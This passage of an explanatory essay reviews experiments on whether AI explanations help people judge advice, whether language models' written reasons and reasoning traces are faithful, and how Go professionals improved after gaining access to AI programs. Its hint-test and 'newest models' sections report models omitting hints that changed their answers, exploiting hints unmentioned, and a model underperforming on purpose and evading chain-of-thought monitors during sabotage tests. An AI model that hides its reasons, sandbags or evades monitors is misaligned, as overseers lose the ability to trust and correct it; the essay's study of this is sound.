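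Poor explanations were not the main problem. For some groups, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand, and these groups were not significantly more accurate than groups who saw highlights from the software. On the beer reviews, however, 70% of people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the system's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A designer who relied on this survey would have chosen the hand-picked phrases without significantly improving accuracy.

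Another version also gave the case against the recommendation whenever the system's confidence was low. As intended, people agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to catch the mistakes the system made with high confidence. They also had to work out which of its uncertain answers were wrong, and an argument on each side was not enough to show which.

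The researchers also asked participants how they had used the system and analysed a sample of the replies. About 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the system's reasoning. Some had used the highlights to read the reviews faster, which is useful but does not help them catch a mistake if the highlights cause them to skip the sentence that matters.

### Showing people the whole formula

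Rudin would not have expected much from highlighted words, since they are post hoc explanations of a network that nobody can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of model she prefers. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that added up weighted facts about each apartment. Some saw the formula, which included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predictions. The model used either two facts or eight, and the researchers made both versions give the same predictions for the apartments they used for comparison.

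People who saw the formula with two facts were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had the accurate picture of the system that Gunning's programme was meant to give users. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of a model with eight facts. Participants adjusted the predictions and usually made them worse, so on average they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

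The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because its formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Anyone who saw the formula could have noticed this. Yet in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who did not.

This disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned that there was a model. The researchers also measured the weight of advice, and found no significant difference between people who saw the simple formula and people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. They suspected that in the earlier experiments the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they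 therefore showed some participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse than people who did not. Both groups corrected the model more when they saw the message, and they no longer differed significantly.

A warning about an unusual case therefore helped people more than a complete account of how the model worked. Developers would still need to know which cases to warn about, and a readable formula can help with that. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartment with three bathrooms by looking for a weakness in the formula. Their participants were trying to estimate a price rather than find faults in the model, and because they received a flat fee, they had no financial reason to study it. Doctors who see an odd rule in a pneumonia model may be more like the researchers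 than the participants.

Most of these results concern decisions, but in the first two experiments the researchers also asked people how confident they were in the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were more confident in its predictions than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Both groups departed from the predictions by the same amount, so a survey alone would have suggested that the formula built trust when people's behavior showed no sign of it. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

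### Do people react to what an explanation contains?

Psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even when the reason contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, asked whether computers could produce the same effect. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but tells the user nothing, as when a program recommends a meal "because the algorithm selected it". Thirty people tried a prototype that gave nutrition advice. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw placebic ones.

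Eiband and colleagues found that the empty explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. They are right to be cautious, because they could easily have missed a sizeable difference with only 30 people in three groups. They also measured perceived trust, and people who rated the two kinds of explanation alike might have acted differently on them.

Other experiments suggest that people notice what explanations contain. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants watched a system classify images and explain each answer. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, even though they could see its answers. Paying attention to the explanations did not make them better judges of the system. People would therefore trust a system too little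 if it gave correct answers for reasons that looked strange to them.

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to decide whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers, with predictions from an AI system. Some participants also saw bogus explanations, which were plausible but reflected the system's reasoning poorly. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw only its predictions. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions. Perhaps a bad explanation persuades people less than no explanation when they have opinions of their own, as many do about Eurovision songs, whereas users of a nutrition program may have little to compare its explanations with. The tasks differ too much to be sure of this.

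Ratings of trust continue to give more encouraging results. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated an AI system with and without a language model's explanations of charts about the system's decisions. The explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood the decisions by about 0.47 standard deviations of the change, and ratings of trust by about 0.39. Statistically, the rise in perceived understanding accounted for 94% of the rise in trust.

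This is what one would expect if people trust a system more because they feel they understand it better, but also if they simply liked the explanations and rated everything higher. Even if the first account is correct, people can feel they understand a system without understanding it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested understanding directly by asking people to guess a model's predictions, and the people who did best were no better at catching the model's worst mistake.

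### Making people think before they see advice

In most of these experiments, the system gave its advice before participants had formed their own view. Bansal and colleagues worried that this made independent thought almost impossible. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of a system's competence and then stop reading the individual explanations. To prevent this, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. A cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think about the case, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause.

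The experiment showed 199 online participants pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose which ingredient to remove to cut the most carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI system correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing a different one. Its explanations listed the ingredients it had recognised, the carbohydrates each replacement would save, and how similar the flavour would be. An attentive user could therefore see when the main source of carbohydrates, such as potatoes, was missing from the list.

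Some participants saw the advice and the explanation immediately. The others were given one of three forcing functions. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds while the system appeared to process the picture, or press a button to see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing functions as a group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences among them.

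When the system was wrong, people who were immediately shown its advice chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The forcing functions reduced this to 48% and raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI help found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so the system's mistakes still did a lot of harm, even to people who had to stop and think.

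Over all the meals, the forcing functions made almost no difference to accuracy. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time without them and 57% of the time with them, well below the 75% that the system achieved by itself. The system was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point improvement on those meals should have raised the total by nearly 5 points. People must therefore have done worse on the meals where the system was right. The averages imply that they accepted right advice about 72% of the time without a forcing function and about 67% of the time with one.

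These figures are rough because they depend on rounded averages, but they suggest that the forcing functions improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they accepted grew from about 8 percentage points to about 19. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so the harm from rejecting slightly more right advice nearly cancelled out the benefit of rejecting more wrong advice. Forcing functions might be worth using when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a dangerous drug, and a waste of time when both mistakes do equal harm.

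Trust ratings would again have been a poor guide. People trusted the versions with forcing functions slightly less, rating them 3.72 out of 5 compared with 3.91, although this difference could be due to chance. When the system was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. A company that chose its design by surveying users would probably choose one that left them more exposed to the system's errors.

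The forcing functions also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys demanding mental work. When the system was wrong, the share of high scorers who chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Every participant who had help from the system also saw explanations, so the experiment compares ways of presenting explanations and cannot show whether they added anything to the advice. The forcing functions might have worked equally well with recommendations alone. The third experiment on apartment prices offers some evidence for this, because people who began by making their own estimates corrected the model about equally well whether or not they could see its formula.

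### Making mistakes easier to find

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often accept wrong advice because checking it is not worth the effort. If someone loses 10 points for a wrong answer and the system is wrong one time in five, she loses 2 points on average by accepting its advice unchecked, so checking makes sense only if it takes less than 2 points' worth of effort. If she can solve the problem herself for 1 point of effort, she will do so, and an explanation makes no difference. If solving it takes 6 points, she will accept the advice unchecked unless an explanation lets her check it for less than 2, so an explanation that takes 5 points of effort to follow would not help.

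To test this account, Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people tried to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system recommended the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the system's route. When the system was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would discover the mistake. The smallest mazes were 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25, and the largest 50 by 50.

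In the first study, the highlighted route did not reduce overreliance in the small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the recommended exit. They also chose the right exit more often, in an unplanned comparison. Both groups received the same advice, and the explanation helped people reject it when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had looked for this effect and had not found it.

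The second study replaced the highlighted line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace the route themselves, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. In the third study, the highlighted line turned blue after it went through a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, but none accepted a wrong answer. All three versions gave almost the same information, and the effect depended on how much work people had to do to use it.

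The other two studies tested whether people were weighing effort against benefits. When the researchers raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, people accepted fewer wrong answers. In the last study, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see the system's route. They were willing to give up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions. These results are hard to explain if overreliance is just a habit that people cannot help.

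These results differ from those of Bansal and colleagues mainly because the explanations differed in content. A highlighted route lets a person test the answer, as Fok and Weld say an explanation should, but highlighted words in a review do not. If the system wrongly classifies a sarcastic review as positive, it will highlight the cheerful words, which look the same as they would in a truly positive review. Buçinca and colleagues got a different result by keeping the explanations the same and changing when people saw them, so that people had more reason to look for a mistake.

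Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the difference to effort instead. They suggest that the reviews were so easy that people did not need explanations, and that the written arguments for the law school questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but a theory is hard to refute when one failure can be attributed to easy questions and another to difficult explanations. It would be more convincing if researchers measured both kinds of effort beforehand and predicted where explanations would help. When Vasconcelos and colleagues made such a prediction about the medium mazes, it was wrong.

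The mazes were also an unusually favourable test. The researchers made sure that every mistake showed up as a line through a wall, and they acknowledge that real explanations are not this good. Highlights on a medical image, for example, give incomplete information about how a model reached its answer. The stakes were low, and some participants found the mazes fun. Even so, the results show that overreliance is not inevitable, and designers can aim for explanations that make mistakes easy to see. A program that reads contracts could show the clause that supports its answer, which a lawyer can check in a few seconds, but it is much less clear what a program that predicts loan defaults could show.

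### What happens when researchers combine the experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) combined the results of experiments that measured how well people performed. On average, people who had both AI advice and explanations did better than people who worked alone, but no better than people who had only the advice. Without an advice-only group, researchers could have attributed the whole improvement to the explanations.

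*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also looked at performance, across 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the system, and to hurt when the system was better. Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from experiments without them. But it matches what Schemmer and colleagues found in a more direct comparison.

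Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies of trust and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is consistent with the other two meta-analyses, because explanations can make people trust a system more without improving their decisions.

These averages cover very different tasks, so they may hide a real benefit in cases like the largest mazes, where the problem was hard to solve but checking was easy. They may also hide harm. In the invented example, when the system was right 60 times in 100, explanations lowered the loan officers' score from 66 to 65. In a meta-analysis of accuracy, this would count as almost no effect, even though the share of wrong advice the officers accepted rose from 40% to 65%.

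## Do the reasons that language models write deserve trust?

Most people now encounter AI explanations in chatbots, which usually give reasons even when nobody asks. These reasons are more of the model's output, unlike feature attributions, which software computes by altering the input or inspecting the network's internal numbers. Attribution scores therefore depend, however imperfectly, on how the model works. A language model writes its reasons the way it writes everything else, by predicting the next words, and nothing in that process checks them against what produced the answer.

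Suppose the bank gives its loan applications to a language model, which recommends refusing one and adds that the applicant's income is too low. The model may have recommended refusal because of her income, or it may have given that reason only because people usually write it after refusing a loan.

Training does little to favour a model giving the accurate reason for its answer over the usual one. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that developers often train models on people's preferences among responses, and that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many took the supporting details in its answers for a description of how the system had worked, although three people who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea.

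### How fluent reasons affect readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. They showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model gave to its answer, which chatbot users don't normally see.

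They scored both by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer had the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

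In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. In one set, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

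People were also less confident when the response began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which this wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became more accurate. Their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

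Kim and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes/no questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses contained only the answer. Others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answers. The last two columns are calculated with the accuracy formula from the previous section, the final one on the assumption that people would behave the same way with a better system.

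| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if Theta is right half the time | Accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the best kind of response depends on how accurate the model is. With a model that is right nine times in ten, people would do better with explanations than with sources alone, because they would overrule it less.

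Explanations also made people less curious, and users who don't ask questions lose a chance to discover mistakes. When Theta was wrong, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave an explanation.

A convincing explanation can leave people worse off than no help at all. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people in five groups of 16 judged whether claims about facts in Wikipedia were true. People with no help were right 59% of the time. Those who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who read passages from Wikipedia, but took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, they were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for people with the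 passages. Nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of this harm the reasons caused.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT write arguments for and against each claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it had got right, which were far more common. ChatGPT could argue for a false claim by inventing evidence. One such claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. In arguing for it, ChatGPT attributed that ranking to Wikipedia, although he ranks fifth.

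*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only an AI system's predictions answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and people who also saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly. The explanations helped whether the system was right or wrong. When it was wrong, 47.5% of people who saw them reached the right answer, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only the prediction. Explanations by experts helped less. Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from written arguments on the same kind of question, so the quality of the writing may matter. The type of question probably matters too, because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, unlike a paragraph about Joe Torre.

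### When users read the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace looks like better evidence of how a model reached its answer than an explanation in the answer, because the model writes the trace first. But users often see only part of the trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models show users a summary and hide the trace.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how reasoning traces affect whether readers accept a model's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Those who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the trace accepted 75% of the right ones and the same 54%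 of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade without informing, but these figures are more favorable to traces. Readers of the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 60%. Arguments for and against the answer raised accuracy by the same amount, mainly by making people more careful. Those readers accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so either gain may be partly luck.

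The ratings are more worrying, because a different model wrote the explanations that participants found most helpful for understanding DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Participants said that 57% of the traces helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer, compared with 83% of the explanations that argued only in the answer's favour. DeepSeek V3 wrote those explanations after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

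*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) notes that a trace can be faithful and still make an error hard to find. The trace may be long and muddled, for example. But someone who wants to learn how the system reached its answer still needs a faithful trace, because a readable one may not show this.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by adding something likely to influence its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasons mention it. Normally nobody knows what a faithful explanation should contain, but in this test the researchers know it should at least mention the hint.

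In 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, introduced the approach of adding cues to prompts and checking whether models cite them in their reasons. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues attributed answers to authorities or arranged the correct options in a pattern. The models changed their answers but never mentioned the cues in their reasons.

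*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. By Young's account, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces in only 25% of the cases in which it had changed the answer, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space does not explain the omission. When training rewarded models for results and they learned to exploit hints, this appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time.

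Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. They changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 70% of these. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

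Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 again and got 75% instead of 39%, so the apparent progress since 2025 may not be real. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A rate from one version of the test is therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is in general, and comparisons are safest between models tested on the same version.

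The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Young's main figures come from another language model, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. By that standard, traces acknowledged the professor's opinion 54% of the time. A second method, which began by searching for telling phrases, gave 97%. A trace can mention the professor and then argue for C on other grounds. Its reader would learn that the professor had an opinion, but not that the opinion determined the answer.

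Traces were least likely to acknowledge a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation (36%), and most likely to acknowledge one presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79%). The low figure may exaggerate the problem, because a model that was close to choosing either of two answers could switch to the hinted one by accident, and a trace that left out the hint would then be accurate. Accidental switches make up a larger share of the changed answers when a hint is weak, and the earlier-conversation hint changed only about one answer in nine.

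*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and the steps in a trace may have contributed to the answer even if the hint was decisive. This is a fair point about the trace as a whole, but a person who asked why the answer had changed would want to know about the hint. The objection also doesn't excuse false statements, such as those described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), where models wrote that they saw no hint in the question while their answers plainly depended on it.

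Other experiments test whether the steps in a trace affect the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably didn't need those steps. Young reports that the results varied widely across tasks, so a single model's traces may deserve more trust on some questions than on others.

Most users read the final answer and not the trace, and the answer usually doesn't mention the hint. A rough keyword search found that the hint was acknowledged in about 87% of the traces in Young's study and 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55% of these cases only the trace mentioned the hint, and in 12% neither the trace nor the answer did.

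Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that training teaches them to use the final answer to present a solution, not to recount how they found it. Either way, the user reads a confident argument for C that doesn't mention the professor.

### The newest models

Developers of the most capable models keep their full traces private, so outsiders can't run Young's test on them in the same way. These developers instead report monitorability, which is how well a monitor (usually another model) can detect misbehaviour by reading the trace. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace that leaves out a great deal can still reveal that a model is cheating on a test.

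OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that monitorability has decreased since the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection in some tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. The company's more detailed model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, an article in the trade publication The Stack.

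OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the traces. The results therefore don't show that Astra misreports its reasons when someone asks about a loan or a rash, but they make a trace with nothing suspicious in it weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for the previous model. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model besides reading its trace.

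Traces could also become less informative if models can solve problems with less written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring, including that the model cannot solve complex problems without written reasoning. If it can do the work internally, the text may show very little of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

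### Reasons that a user can check

Fok and Weld's point about mazes also applies to written reasons. Someone who can check an answer doesn't need to know how the model found it. A valid proof establishes its theorem, and a cited page can confirm the population of Brazil whether or not the model used that page.

Sometimes a reader can spot a wrong answer from the explanation alone, without opening a source. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. Three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. The contradictions helped, since people accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. But people still usually missed or ignored them.

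Sources can only help people who open them, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, and people who opened none were right 24% of the time. Those who opened sources may simply have been more careful. They were still wrong in nearly two thirds of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sources outside the experiment can be worse. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources didn't support, and in which ChatGPT invented sources.

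A proof is of little use to someone who can't tell whether its steps are valid. Palod and colleagues chose participants who knew enough to engage with an explanation but too little to verify the answer themselves. A computer can do the checking instead. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and the program computes the answer. The explanation is then faithful by design, because the program produced the answer, and anyone can rerun it. Someone still has to check that the program matches the question, and few everyday questions can be turned into programs.

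Checking an explanation also can't reveal what it leaves out. A contract may contain the clause a model cites and a later clause that cancels it. There is even less to check when a model makes a prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan.

Faithfulness is essential when the question is about the system itself. Suppose the bank's language model refuses an applicant in a letter that cites her low income and a late payment. Both facts are true, and she can check them against her records. But the model might still have approved the same application under a different name, and nothing in the letter would reveal this. To find out, the bank would have to change the name and run the application again, which amounts to a hint test with her name as the hint.

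## Did Go players improve because they could see the machine's reasoning?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, nearly all of whom said that no human would have played it. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers looked into the program and estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. That estimate measured how unusual the move was but didn't explain why it was good. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before responding, and lost the game.

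Several studies have found that professional Go players make better moves than they did before AlphaGo. Some researchers attribute the improvement to later programs that showed players the program's reasoning as well as its moves. If this is right, Go is strong evidence that explanations make people better at a task, because professionals play tournament games without a program's help and databases record every move.

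### How to score a professional's move

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used a program stronger than any human to judge professionals' moves. They call their measure the Human-AI Gap. It is the win probability a player loses by making their own move instead of the move the program prefers:

gap = V(S_AI) − V(S_human).

S_AI is the position after the program's move, S_human is the position after the player's move, and V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning from a position. If the program's move gives the player a 55.0% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51.5%, the gap is 3.5 percentage points. If the player makes the same move as the program, the gap is zero.

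A gap of 3.5 points is about the average for the professionals in the study. The median was only 1.7, so most gaps were below the average, and a smaller number of bad mistakes pulled it up. Counting how often players choose the program's move would be simpler, but it would treat a move nearly as good as the program's the same as a blunder.

Shin and colleagues checked whether the gap reflects how well people play. Winners had an average gap of 3.43 points, compared with 3.88 for losers. They also examined the games of a 13-year-old professional who confessed to using a program during an online match in 2020. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in her other games. A smaller gap can therefore come from copying a program as well as from getting better at Go. Secret copying probably doesn't explain the study's main results, since those games ended in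 March 2020 and cheating is much harder when the players sit at the same board.

### What changed when players had programs of their own

The main data cover 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. After AlphaGo beat Lee, the gap hardly changed for a year and a half. It then fell markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Anyone could run it and build study tools around it. Almost all of the improvement was in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, players did no better than before AlphaGo.

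Shin and colleagues attribute the delay to what players could see. DeepMind never released AlphaGo. Players could study the games it had played, including 50 against itself that DeepMind published in May 2017, but these showed only the moves, and players argued heatedly about the reasons for them. With Leela Zero and a display tool such as Lizzie, a player could load a game she had just lost and go through it move by move. At each point, the screen showed the moves the program rated as promising, the win probability of each, and how the program predicted the game would continue. If she still thought her own move was better, she could play it and see how the program would respond.

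Shin and colleagues call this the program's reasoning process. They conclude that AI systems will improve human decisions more if people can understand the systems' outputs rather than having to memorise them.

They support this conclusion with a comparison based on military service. South Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Professionals in the army can play at most about one tournament game a month, and they lack the time and computers to study with a program. The researchers compared players who spent at least six months in the army after the programs appeared with players who were not serving at the time. The soldiers did not improve. After the open-source programs came out, the other players' gap fell by 0.28 points relative to the soldiers', which is unlikely to be due to chance. Between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero, the relative fall was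 0.08 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

Army service itself might make players worse, so Shin and colleagues also looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo. Service made no significant difference to their gap.

This is good evidence that players learned from having access to the programs, but much weaker evidence about why. The estimate for the AlphaGo period is so uncertain that a relative fall of 0.3 points, as large as the fall after Leela Zero, would also fit the data. The comparison therefore can't establish that players learned less from AlphaGo's moves than from Leela Zero's reasoning. Besides lacking access to the reasoning, the soldiers had no program to tell them the best move, and they missed much of what other players were discovering.

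### More answers as well as more reasons

Leela Zero showed players its choice of move in many more positions than AlphaGo had, and gave more information about each choice. AlphaGo's published games showed its choices only in positions from those games, while Leela Zero would recommend a move in any position, including those from a player's own games. Players might have improved just as much if the screen had shown only the recommended move. To find out, researchers would have to compare players who saw only the recommended move with players who also saw the win probabilities and expected continuations.

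It is also debatable whether win probabilities and continuations are explanations, but there is a good case that they are. A program like Leela Zero chooses its move by exploring continuations and estimating who would win, so displaying these shows part of what produced the choice. That makes the display more faithful than many explanations in loan letters or from chatbots. A player who asks why her move was bad can see the reply that refutes it.

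But the program doesn't state a principle that she could apply elsewhere, such as when a group of stones is strong enough to leave alone. She has to work that out from the examples. A continuation is also a series of recommended moves, so it gives her more answers. In a discussion of an essay by Karlsson, one reader similarly argued that seeing refutations and questioning the program may help players a great deal, even if they learn mostly by recognising patterns from many examples.

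*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) quotes an interview with Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. He says that players used to replay a game together and discuss which moves had been mistakes. In his view, programs made this discussion almost meaningless because they show the exact win probability after every move. If it drops from 60% to 40%, the move was an error. This sounds more like having his work marked than having it explained. Prompt and accurate marking can help a student a great deal, even if the teacher writes no comments.

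The dates are also a problem, because Leela Zero was not the first strong program that players could run themselves. An update in February 2017 made an earlier program, Leela, at least as good as the best humans, and Leela also showed several good moves with the win probability of each. Choi and colleagues treat that month as the turning point. They studied 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, focusing on the first 30 moves. Before the update, professionals lost an average of 2.47 points of win probability per move compared with the program's choice. Afterwards they lost about 0.76 points less, an improvement of roughly 30%, and the weekly averages began to improve straight after the release.

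So players could already see candidate moves and win probabilities from another program, Leela, during the last eight months of the period in which they supposedly had only AlphaGo's moves to learn from. If Leela helped them immediately, the 2020 study dates their access to reasoning too late. If they needed many months to adopt Leela and learn from it, they may have needed as long to learn from AlphaGo's games, and some of the improvement after October 2017 may have come from those games. Either way, it is hard to infer from the dates that players needed to see reasoning before they could improve.

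### Who gained the most

Choi and colleagues found that the moves of players under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than those of older players, and that teenagers improved most. Players in China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where there was less interest in the programs. AlphaGo had played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and people there searched for it on Google about 20 times as much as people in Japan did.

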